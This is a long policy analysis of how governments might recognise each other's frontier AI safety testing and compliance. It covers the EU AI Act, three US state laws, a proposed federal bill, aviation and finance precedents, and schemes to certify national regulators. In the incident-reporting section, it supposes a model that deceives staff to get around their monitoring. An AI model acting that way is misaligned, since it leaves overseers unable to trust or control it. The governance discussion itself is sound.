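Five or more successes: ≈ 15%

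In about three cases out of ten, then, the second laboratory would report a success rate of 10% or less, or of 50% or more, for the same model on the same test. With 100 attempts, chance would almost never produce results that far apart. At $168 each, 100 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $16,800, which is little for a government. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running until the estimate is precise or stable enough. If both countries agreed on such a stopping rule, they could at least tell a real disagreement from one caused by chance.

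### The Oxford proposal

In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) proposed that the frontier AI law the British government was then preparing should cover foreign developers without claiming too much power outside Britain. Their proposal drew on a meeting of experts at Oxford. British authorities would accept credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. A clause on harmful effects would bring a developer under the law if its systems might do Britain "substantial and foreseeable" damage.

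The long-term hope was for a system in which evaluators and regulators give each other assurances across borders. No state can set that up alone, so the British law would begin with something close to unilateral recognition.

If this law had been in force on 1 September 2026, a careful British regulator could not have called any American assessment of Mythos 5.1 a credible assurance. American organisations comparable to AISI had reportedly received the model, so an assessment probably existed. But the American review was voluntary, and the testers had no obligation to tell Britain what they had found. The stated purpose of the later request was to secure American systems, and a model that is safe enough for a patched federal network can still endanger a British hospital with old software.

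The regulator would then have turned to the emergency power. The effects clause is well designed for such a case, since it could apply to Anthropic even if Mythos 5.1 had no British users. A criminal who got into an American partner's account could still attack a British company. But the regulator would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and it would normally get that evidence from AISI's tests. It might have been able to rely on the results for Mythos 5, at the risk of understating what the new model could do.

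Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent safety testing mandatory. A British law could have made testing a condition of selling Fable 5.1 in Britain, and AISI would also have learned a good deal about Mythos 5.1 by testing Fable 5.1 with its safeguards off. Such a law would work against a reluctant developer but less well against a reluctant American government, which could turn its request into an export licence requirement, as it did in June, and test in court whether that was legal. Anthropic could then obey both governments only by withdrawing Fable 5.1 from Britain.

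The proposal would be stronger if it defined "credible" more strictly. Britain could accept an American assurance only if it received the full report and AISI could repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model. In return, AISI could share its results with CAISI, which has much less money and could use them. The agreement would still depend on Washington's consent, but both governments would lose useful evidence if it ended.

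Caputo and colleagues suggested offering free evaluations and safety certificates to developers of open-weight models. This part of the proposal doesn't require a foreign government's consent, because AISI can download a published model and test it.

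## Recognition of outside compliance in the European Union and the American states

Britain has no law that requires a frontier developer to test its models or report on them. The European Union has one, and California, New York and Illinois have each passed one since September 2025. All four require documents and reports, and Illinois also requires an audit, but none issues a licence for a frontier model. A developer that sells in all four will want to know how much of this work it can do once for all of them.

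### How the AI Act reaches a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act covers a Toronto company that sells a customer in Lyon online access to a general-purpose model, even if the company has no office in Europe. For finished applications, or AI systems, the Act also covers foreign providers if the system's output is used in the Union. It therefore applies to an Ohio firm whose software ranks job applicants for a German employer, even though the software never leaves Ohio.

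The Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with systemic risk. It presumes such a risk once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards as an attacker would, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. It must also keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

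A provider from outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before the model goes on sale. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the EU AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The requirement gives European officials a contact under the jurisdiction of European courts, but the representative does not approve the model.

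The AI Office is part of the Commission, which alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A developer therefore deals with one regulator instead of 27, and the Finnish authorities cannot use the Act to demand a second safety evaluation because they distrust the first. National authorities can still apply other laws. In 2023, for example, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month after the Italian data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data.

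Other countries have little to recognise, because a provider that complies with the Act has no permit to show in Brazil, for example. It has only its own documents and the fact that the AI Office has not acted against it. The AI Office may have read the documents closely and found nothing wrong, or it may not have reviewed them yet. A Brazilian regulator could still accept the provider's evaluation report as evidence, but it would be relying more on the developer's work than on the AI Office's.

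### Conformity assessment and Article 39

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems come closer to licensing. These systems include software that ranks job applicants or judges whether someone should get credit. Before selling one, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the legal requirements. Most providers can do the assessment themselves. Unless they have fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, providers of some biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. AI in medical devices usually goes through the outside check that medical device law already requires.

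A provider that follows harmonised standards gets a presumption of conformity, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of assessment procedure affects the requirements assessors must meet.

EU member states must recognise certificates from each other's notified bodies, so a certificate from a Portuguese body is valid in Finland. Article 39 would let assessors outside the Union issue such certificates too. According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, the EU must first have an agreement with the assessor's country, and the assessor must either meet the requirements for European notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". The provision's recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article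 39*, links mutual recognition of assessment results to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade.

None of the EU's mutual recognition agreements appears to cover AI yet. The agreements, with the United States, Japan and Australia among others, list the products they cover sector by sector and are older than the AI Act. The EU would probably have to negotiate a new agreement, or add a chapter to an old one, before a laboratory in Boston could certify anything under the Act.

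Even then, the EU would be recognising the laboratory's certificate, not American law. If the EU signed such an agreement with South Korea, a laboratory in Seoul could test a Korean face-recognition system and issue a certificate valid in Europe, but only by testing it against European requirements. A certificate of compliance with Korean requirements would still have no effect in the EU.

If the EU recognised the Korean rules themselves, it would have to let in products built to them, even where they were looser than its own. The manufacturer would gain far more from this than from Article 39, because it could design one product to one set of rules. Under Article 39, it doesn't need a European assessor but still has to design to EU rules. The EU gives up much less under Article 39, which is presumably why the Act provides for it.

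An agreement with the United States under Article 39 would do little to help the developer of a frontier model. A general-purpose model needs no certificate from a notified body, so the agreement would not spare Anthropic any of its duties as a model provider.

### Three state laws with similar texts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the model for the laws in New York and Illinois. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. Later training counts towards the threshold. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

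New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same compute threshold. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
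|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Law modelled on the other two |
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed at least yearly | Published | Published, updated yearly |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | Regularly |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
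| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they form a national standard in practice, since developers release their models nationwide. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White call New York's law "another unique state standard", citing its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The two views are compatible. The laws share enough content that a developer can prepare for all three at once, but it still has to report to each state separately.

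The biggest difference is that Illinois SB 315 requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the California, New York and EU rules, which generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The Illinois law also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

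SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, but giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore send an unreleased model to AISI in London for testing without first publishing that report.

### Letting federal compliance count

SB 53 allows California to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

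Once the office designates a federal standard, a developer can declare that it will follow that standard. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident rules as long as it meets the standard. If the developer fails to meet the standard, it also breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer meets the conditions for it.

This recognition is unilateral and narrow. The developer would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports. Because the clause covers only federal standards, a report to the EU AI Office or New York cannot replace one to California. The statute also makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws.

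Federal guidance is often optional, but a developer that chose to follow designated guidance in place of California's rules could face a California penalty for failing to meet that guidance. Developers might then prefer the state rule, which has a fixed deadline.

New York added a similar clause when it amended its law in 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), developers that use the clause must send the state copies of their federal reports. California's clause does not require this, so its officials might learn of an incident later than New York's. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will decide which federal standards qualify, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

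California does not appear to have used its clause. It has had little to designate, because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and the June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing but did not require incident reporting. Developers cannot rely on New York's clause until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California is more flexible about which documents it accepts than about recognizing compliance with other governments' rules. A developer can meet the transparency duty by putting the required information in a system card, the technical report that developers usually publish with a new model. The developer can use a card it wrote for the EU or for its customers.

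### One developer in four jurisdictions

Suppose the Toronto company has revenue of $800 million, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and releases it in the EU and throughout the United States in February 2028. If Congress has not changed the law by then, the company has to comply with the EU rules and all three state laws. If it had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU would still presume systemic risk, but the model would be below the threshold in California and New York.

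A company can write most of its safety framework once and use it in both the EU and the American states. The state laws cover similar subjects, including how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, protects the model's weights and responds to incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for a framework.

The EU would require extra chapters, however. California defines catastrophic risk as the possibility that a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A model that could manipulate voters on a large scale might therefore pose a systemic risk under EU rules while falling well outside California's definition.

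The company can also reuse its test results by publishing summaries in one system card and giving the AI Office the details it would rather keep private. California lets it redact trade secrets and security information from published documents if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

Some compliance work serves only one jurisdiction. The authorised representative, the copyright policy and the summary of training data are for the EU. New York requires large developers to file disclosure statements and help pay to run the scheme, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. The company sends each of the three states summaries of risk from its internal use of its models, though it may be able to send them all the same text.

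Incident reports are harder to combine. For example, the company might discover on Monday 6 March that its model has deceived staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that all three states count as a critical incident. If the deadlines run from the discovery, the New York and Illinois reports are due on Thursday 9 March and the California report on 21 March. In Illinois the company must notify both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains. The simplest course would be to send everyone the same report by Thursday.

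This would not work for every incident, because the definitions differ. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, but the EU code of practice calls for a report on such a serious security breach within five days. The company would have to check each definition before deciding whom to tell, unless it reported every incident to all the authorities.

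The Illinois audit would determine whether the company had done what the law and its own framework required, such as running the tests it promised before release. It would not necessarily determine whether those tests were any good, so a developer could be found to have fully followed a lax framework.

California, New York and the EU would not have to accept the audit as proof of anything. It could still affect the company in California, where a developer that breaks its own framework can be penalised up to $1 million. If an Illinois auditor reported that the company had skipped a promised test, California's attorney general could use the finding to start a case. A clean audit would be less useful to the company, though it might help show that its public statements about safety were reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 accepts that as a defence to a charge of misleading the public.

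The largest penalty could come from Europe. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the Toronto company, 3% is $24 million.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress could spare developers some of the work of complying with state AI laws by overriding those laws, known as federal pre-emption. Most attempts have failed or lacked the force of a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

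In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its law in May with one based on giving notice, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, even without pre-emption.

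The most serious attempt is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, which a new official in the Commerce Department would license. The bill would not create a licence for the models themselves.

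These assessors would go further than the Illinois auditors by judging whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That is much harder to judge than whether the developer followed its own plan, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office also said the bill would federalise those state laws.

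The Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", her term for overriding weaker state laws while keeping more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

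Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports on a 1 December debate where Matt Schruers of the tech trade group CCIA argued for one national standard, saying that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. That may be true of state AI laws in general, but it is a weak objection to SB 53, which puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. This would also give companies a common standard if the states then had no reason to go further.

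Under a federal floor, the Toronto company would still have more than one set of American duties. If the federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident, it would override California's 15-day limit but not the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois. New York could not accept the federal reports under its equivalence clause, because the clause requires a federal rule that is equivalent to the state's or stricter.

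It can also be hard to say which of two laws is more protective. The federal bill as introduced counts a developer as large if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would be large under the federal bill but not under California's law, while a company with $700 million in revenue and $900 million in spending would be large only under California's. Because each law is more protective in one of these cases, Congress would have to say whether courts should compare whole laws or single provisions.

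The bill as introduced would also limit what the federal government can do to a developer. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model only after at least a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

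The federal government could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Anthropic had none of these protections against the June 2026 order on Fable 5. But that order rested on export-control grounds, and a future secretary could argue that the bill does not cover them.

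## Aviation, finance and proposals to certify national AI regulators

Governments recognise very little of each other's compliance work on AI, but in aviation and finance they have relied on foreign regulators for decades. The most detailed proposal for doing the same with AI borrows heavily from aviation and would certify national regulators instead of companies or models.

### How one country accepts another's aircraft

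National aviation authorities issue type certificates, which approve a design such as the Airbus A320, and airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a particular aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise airworthiness certificates and crew licences from the country that registered the aircraft, provided the requirements behind them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that China has written this condition into its own aviation law.

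A Kenyan airliner can therefore land in Shanghai without a Chinese certificate, but the convention does not oblige China to approve the same design for its own airlines. An authority normally has to validate a foreign type certificate first, and bilateral agreements reduce this work. Under the agreement between the European Union and the United States, in force since 2011, each side accepts many of the other's findings and focuses its own review on new features and differences between the two sets of rules.

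ICAO audits the national authorities that certify aircraft and pilots, but does not certify either itself. The audits cover the authorities' legislation, their licensing and how they resolve safety problems. If the auditors doubt that a country can properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, they can record a "Significant Safety Concern". After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

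Individual countries impose the penalties for failing to meet ICAO standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, checks whether foreign aviation authorities meet them and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its authority does not. Because the FAA assesses the authority rather than each airline, a careful airline can lose its US routes if its government supervises badly.

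### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, and other authorities largely relied on its work. The aircraft had new flight control software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigations found that the FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees and had not fully understood how powerful the software had become.

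China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the European regulator did so a day later. The FAA, whose certificate both had accepted, waited until 13 March. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The European regulator finished its own review before clearing it in January 2021, with extra conditions. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

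The agreement between the EU and the United States survived, but the European regulator said it would examine more of Boeing's later designs itself. Reliance on the FAA had always been a matter of degree, and the regulator reduced it without renegotiating the agreement.

International audits were unlikely to catch this failure. They mostly check whether a country has the laws, staff and procedures for good oversight, and the United States had all of them. Anyone who certifies AI regulators could make the same mistake by approving a country that has an excellent statute but whose officials leave most of the testing of a new model to its developer.

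### What British financial firms lost

A bank or broker licensed in one country normally needs another licence in each other country where it sells its services. *The Magnificent Seven* (Foster, 2024) reviews how governments waive this requirement. The EU's passport is among the most generous of these waivers. A firm authorised in one member state can serve customers in all the others under its home licence, because the member states share a body of financial law and a court to settle disputes about it.

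About 5,500 British firms held at least one passport in 2016, and all of them lost their passports when Britain left the single market at the end of 2020. Britain had copied EU law into its own, so its financial rules were still almost identical to the EU's, but EU countries were no longer committed to recognising British licences.

The remaining option was equivalence, which the European Commission grants on its own authority. The Commission assesses whether a foreign country's rules and supervision achieve the same results as the EU's, even if the texts differ. Foster reports that EU law provides for equivalence decisions in about ten sectors, and that the Commission had made them for 39 countries. These decisions do not cover ordinary lending or deposit-taking, so a British bank could not have used them to replace its whole passport, even if the Commission had been sympathetic.

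The Commission granted Britain equivalence in few areas. It accepted British clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and pay if one of them fails, because European banks depended on them. That decision is temporary and currently runs until June 2028. The Commission did not grant equivalence to British share-trading venues, and in January 2021 Amsterdam overtook London as Europe's busiest centre for trading shares. Many firms opened subsidiaries in Dublin, Paris or Frankfurt, with their own licences, managers and capital. A large bank could afford this, but a small adviser with a few clients in Spain may have found it cheaper to give up those clients.

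Equivalence can also end for reasons unrelated to finance. In 2019, during a dispute over Switzerland's general treaty relations with the EU, the Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse even though they had not become any less safe.

Britain's own system for foreign clearing houses is more finely graded, and probably a better model for AI. The Treasury must first find the home country's rules equivalent, and then the Bank of England decides how important the clearing house is. The Bank leaves most supervision of less important clearing houses to the home regulator, but supervises systemically important ones itself unless it is satisfied that compliance at home is comparable. A British AI regulator could likewise accept foreign tests of a less capable model but insist on repeating the tests for a new model as capable as Mythos.

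### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues, twelve researchers from universities, think tanks and Microsoft, propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards for frontier AI and could reliably enforce them. Each country's own regulator would license and inspect companies.

Besides ICAO, the proposal draws on the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering and puts weak performers on a black or grey list. The task force assesses results as well as laws, using 11 measures of effectiveness, and the AI organisation would probably do something similar.

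The authors leave the standards open but sketch one version, in which a certified country would have to license:

- the development and deployment of models above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ operations;
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing to train models;
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 data-centre chips.

Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, and would have to account for all the chips they bought. The two example thresholds fit together fairly well. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits, so for 1,000 of them doing useful work at 40% of their peak rate:

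1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

The smallest data centre that needed a licence could therefore train the smallest model that needed one in about a month. But 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the EU's present threshold for systemic risk, and the paper expected regulators to adjust its figure as algorithms improved.

The organisation would have no power to punish anyone. Its members would pass laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips, models and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt these trade restrictions before it could be certified.

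This last condition addresses a problem that often makes international agreements fail. Punishing a violator also hurts the punisher, so each member waits for another to act. Here the restrictions would already be in every member's law, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its law. The paper acknowledges that the stronger version would be harder to launch, and that if a few large markets left, more and more members could follow.

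Advocates of certifying national AI regulators cite aviation as grounds for optimism. Accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year of the Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and navigation would have prevented many accidents without any treaty, so these figures do not measure ICAO's contribution.

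### Brazil outside the scheme

Suppose the EU, the United States, Japan and most other large markets have joined, but Brazil has no licensing law for frontier models. The organisation reviews Brazil's statutes, finds that nobody supervises the country's large data centres, and refuses certification.

In a hypothetical case, a Brazilian aircraft manufacturer has used a large model trained in São Paulo to help design a wing. A German airline can no longer import the aircraft because its supply chain includes AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. The manufacturer might redesign the wing with an American model, but the United States may have stopped exporting models to Brazil. The manufacturer could also work without frontier AI or move its design office to Portugal. The data centre in São Paulo keeps its chips but cannot get new ones from member countries, so it gradually falls behind.

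Brazil could build its own regulator, which would take years, or ask the organisation to monitor Brazilian developers directly, as a service. International staff would then do the technical work, and Brazil would impose fines and issue court orders. Trager and colleagues expect this to be cheaper for smaller countries and perhaps quicker. It might also be more convincing. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared international inspections to those of a lift company. People would have less confidence in a lift if a notice said that its owner had inspected it.

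Once Brazil passes, its aircraft can enter Germany again. Under the stronger version, it must also bar imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified neighbours, which may include some of its main trading partners. Certification is necessary but not sufficient for chip exports under the proposal, so Washington could still require a licence for Brazil because of the risk of diversion, as it has since November 2026.

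Brazil might challenge the import ban at the World Trade Organization. According to the proposal, the ban could survive because trade law allows restrictions that are necessary to protect life or essential security. A tribunal would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributed to it, how far it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was available. The ban would be easy to defend for a chatbot that could help someone make a weapon, but much harder for an aircraft, because turning it away at Hamburg would make the model in São Paulo safer only by putting pressure on the Brazilian government.

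### Access to chips as the incentive

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using only limits on chip exports to press countries to regulate frontier AI. Governments would first develop their own rules for training runs above about 10²⁶ operations, starting with advance notice and risk assessments and perhaps ending with official approval. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national regimes, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country whose regime the agency had not found compliant.

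Belfield models his proposal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that have not accepted the IAEA's safeguards. The IAEA was also set up to spread the benefits of nuclear energy, and Belfield wants his proposed agency to promote access to AI in the same way.

Under this plan, Brazil could keep selling its aircraft in Germany regardless of what software had designed the wing, and would lose access only to the next generation of chips. This penalty is narrower, and it is also far easier to apply, because recognising a shipment of servers is much simpler than determining whether AI helped design a wing.

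Belfield contrasts his proposed agency, which would monitor individual companies and facilities, with Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify whole jurisdictions, though he sees the two approaches as points on a spectrum. His agency would also have to judge national regimes, since it would decide which countries could import chips.

A third plan, from the campaign group ControlAI, would operate within a single country. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and data centres with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a compute licence. Companies that build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically if they did not significantly increase the model's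 capabilities. The regulator could also ban certain systems, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks.

At 16-bit precision, 10¹⁷ operations per second is the peak output of about 101 H100s. This threshold is much stricter than the American remote-access limit, which corresponds to 758 H100s. A university could need a compute licence for a cluster that no one would use to train a frontier model.

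ControlAI's plan does not cover foreign licences. Suppose a London start-up builds a product on Claude, which Anthropic trained in the United States, where no model licence exists. The start-up would need an application licence, but that licence is for products built on a licensed model. The British regulator could assess Claude itself, refuse it, or accept some American document instead. The plan does not specify which, though most companies in Britain would face this question long before they trained a model.

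| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | An international organisation | An international agency, building on national regulators | A national regulator |
| What they check | A country's laws and its ability to enforce them | National rules, then companies and data centres | Training runs, data centres and applications |
| Penalty | Loss of export markets, and possibly of AI inputs | Loss of access to large quantities of new chips | Loss of licence, deletion of the system, prosecution |
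| Why join | To sell to members and buy from them | To keep buying advanced chips | Companies must comply; countries gain nothing from others |

### Checking compliance

Customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a wing whether an AI model helped to design it, so they would have to rely on the manufacturer's declaration. It might take a whistleblower to expose a false one. The import rule would work best for products that are plainly AI, such as a chatbot or access to a model over the internet, but these do not pass through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export control frameworks would have to keep evolving.

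Another danger is that countries comply only on paper. The Financial Action Task Force found 76% of countries compliant with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the task force may have improved countries' laws more than their banks' practices.

Belfield has an easier task because large training runs need huge, visible installations. He would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Random audits would check that the chips were where the registry listed them. Whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it, so sellers would have a reason to check their buyers. He would begin monitoring developers by comparing what companies publish with what they have promised, and leave inspections for later. The IAEA took thirteen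 years to agree on its model terms for inspections.

He also relied on assessments that chip smuggling was relatively small. That was reasonable in 2024, but American prosecutors have since described schemes worth billions of dollars. His registry would have helped in the Megaspeed case, where two years of investigation have not publicly established whether the chips are still in their racks. It would not have shown who was using them remotely, because that would require reports from the data centres.

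The compute threshold may be a bigger weakness. As of October 2026, even the strongest released Chinese models had apparently been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Belfield accepts that his plan would make much less sense if developers could use better algorithms to reach the frontier with less computing, or could spread a training run over many small sites.

### Military projects and control of the certifier

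Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal any AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A government that disliked the standards could therefore avoid them by moving its leading laboratory under the defence ministry. Trager and colleagues reply that private companies do most frontier research, that arms control is slow, and that waiting for it would leave civilian risks unregulated. They also hope that civilian rules will become a benchmark for armies and a way to test monitoring methods.

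The first of these replies depends on governments leaving AI to companies, which is less certain now that the United States treats frontier models as security assets. The NPT provides little reassurance, because its inspections verify only the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons.

Whoever runs the certifying body could also misuse it. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for a few developers, so those companies would heavily influence the standards. Governments might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets, or deny certification to punish an opponent. The proposal would give seats to countries with and without frontier AI and to technical and civil society groups. It suggests copying the IAEA's board, which reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

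Reserved seats might persuade the United States and China to join, but they would also give both governments a say in whether their own regulators passed. If an American regulator were as lenient as the FAA was with Boeing, the United States would still help decide whether to certify it.

The proposal protects secrets by leaving inspections to domestic regulators. A country could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it, much as intelligence agencies pass warnings to the IAEA without naming their sources. That would keep an algorithm from leaking, but other members would have to take the recommendation on trust. Britain might accept such a recommendation from the United States, but China almost certainly would not.

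### Countries that can do without

Access to chips is a strong incentive for Malaysia or the Emirates but a much weaker one for China. Belfield argues that an independent supply chain is years if not decades away, and that nobody can stockpile advanced chips for long because each generation soon becomes obsolete. He adds that a chips agreement would be less hostile than the existing controls because it would give China a way to regain access.

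But Beijing has already turned away many of the chips that Washington cleared. Chinese companies wanted those chips, so withholding them hurts the companies, but it may not sway a government willing to accept the same shortage to build up its own chipmakers. Belfield himself thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely.

The import restrictions in the other proposal would put more pressure on China, because it sells to almost every country. They would also be very expensive to apply. If Chinese manufacturers use Chinese models throughout their design work, Germany would have to give up a large share of its imports or pretend not to know how they were designed.

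Both international schemes depend heavily on the United States. Belfield's requires only the few countries that dominate the chip supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), but American chip designers are essential to it. If the United States stayed out of the other scheme, members would have to exclude American models and many American products, and most members have no comparable models of their own. To address this, the proposal would start with a smaller group and expand, on the theory that even a reluctant state will comply once most large markets demand it. That approach worked in aviation partly because the United States convened the founding conference.

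Their proposal also started from the assumption, in 2023, that leading states would probably soon adopt licensing, or something close to it, together with liability. That assumption has held up poorly. The American executive order of June 2026 disclaims mandatory licensing, so an international body would not have much of an American system to certify.

### Britain's plan for global standards

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. More than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China had signed. Hours later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the assembly an "honest broker" to draw up "a single set of global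 principles and standards" for frontier AI, as reported in The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Although Trump spoke first, his position plainly covers Burnham's proposal.

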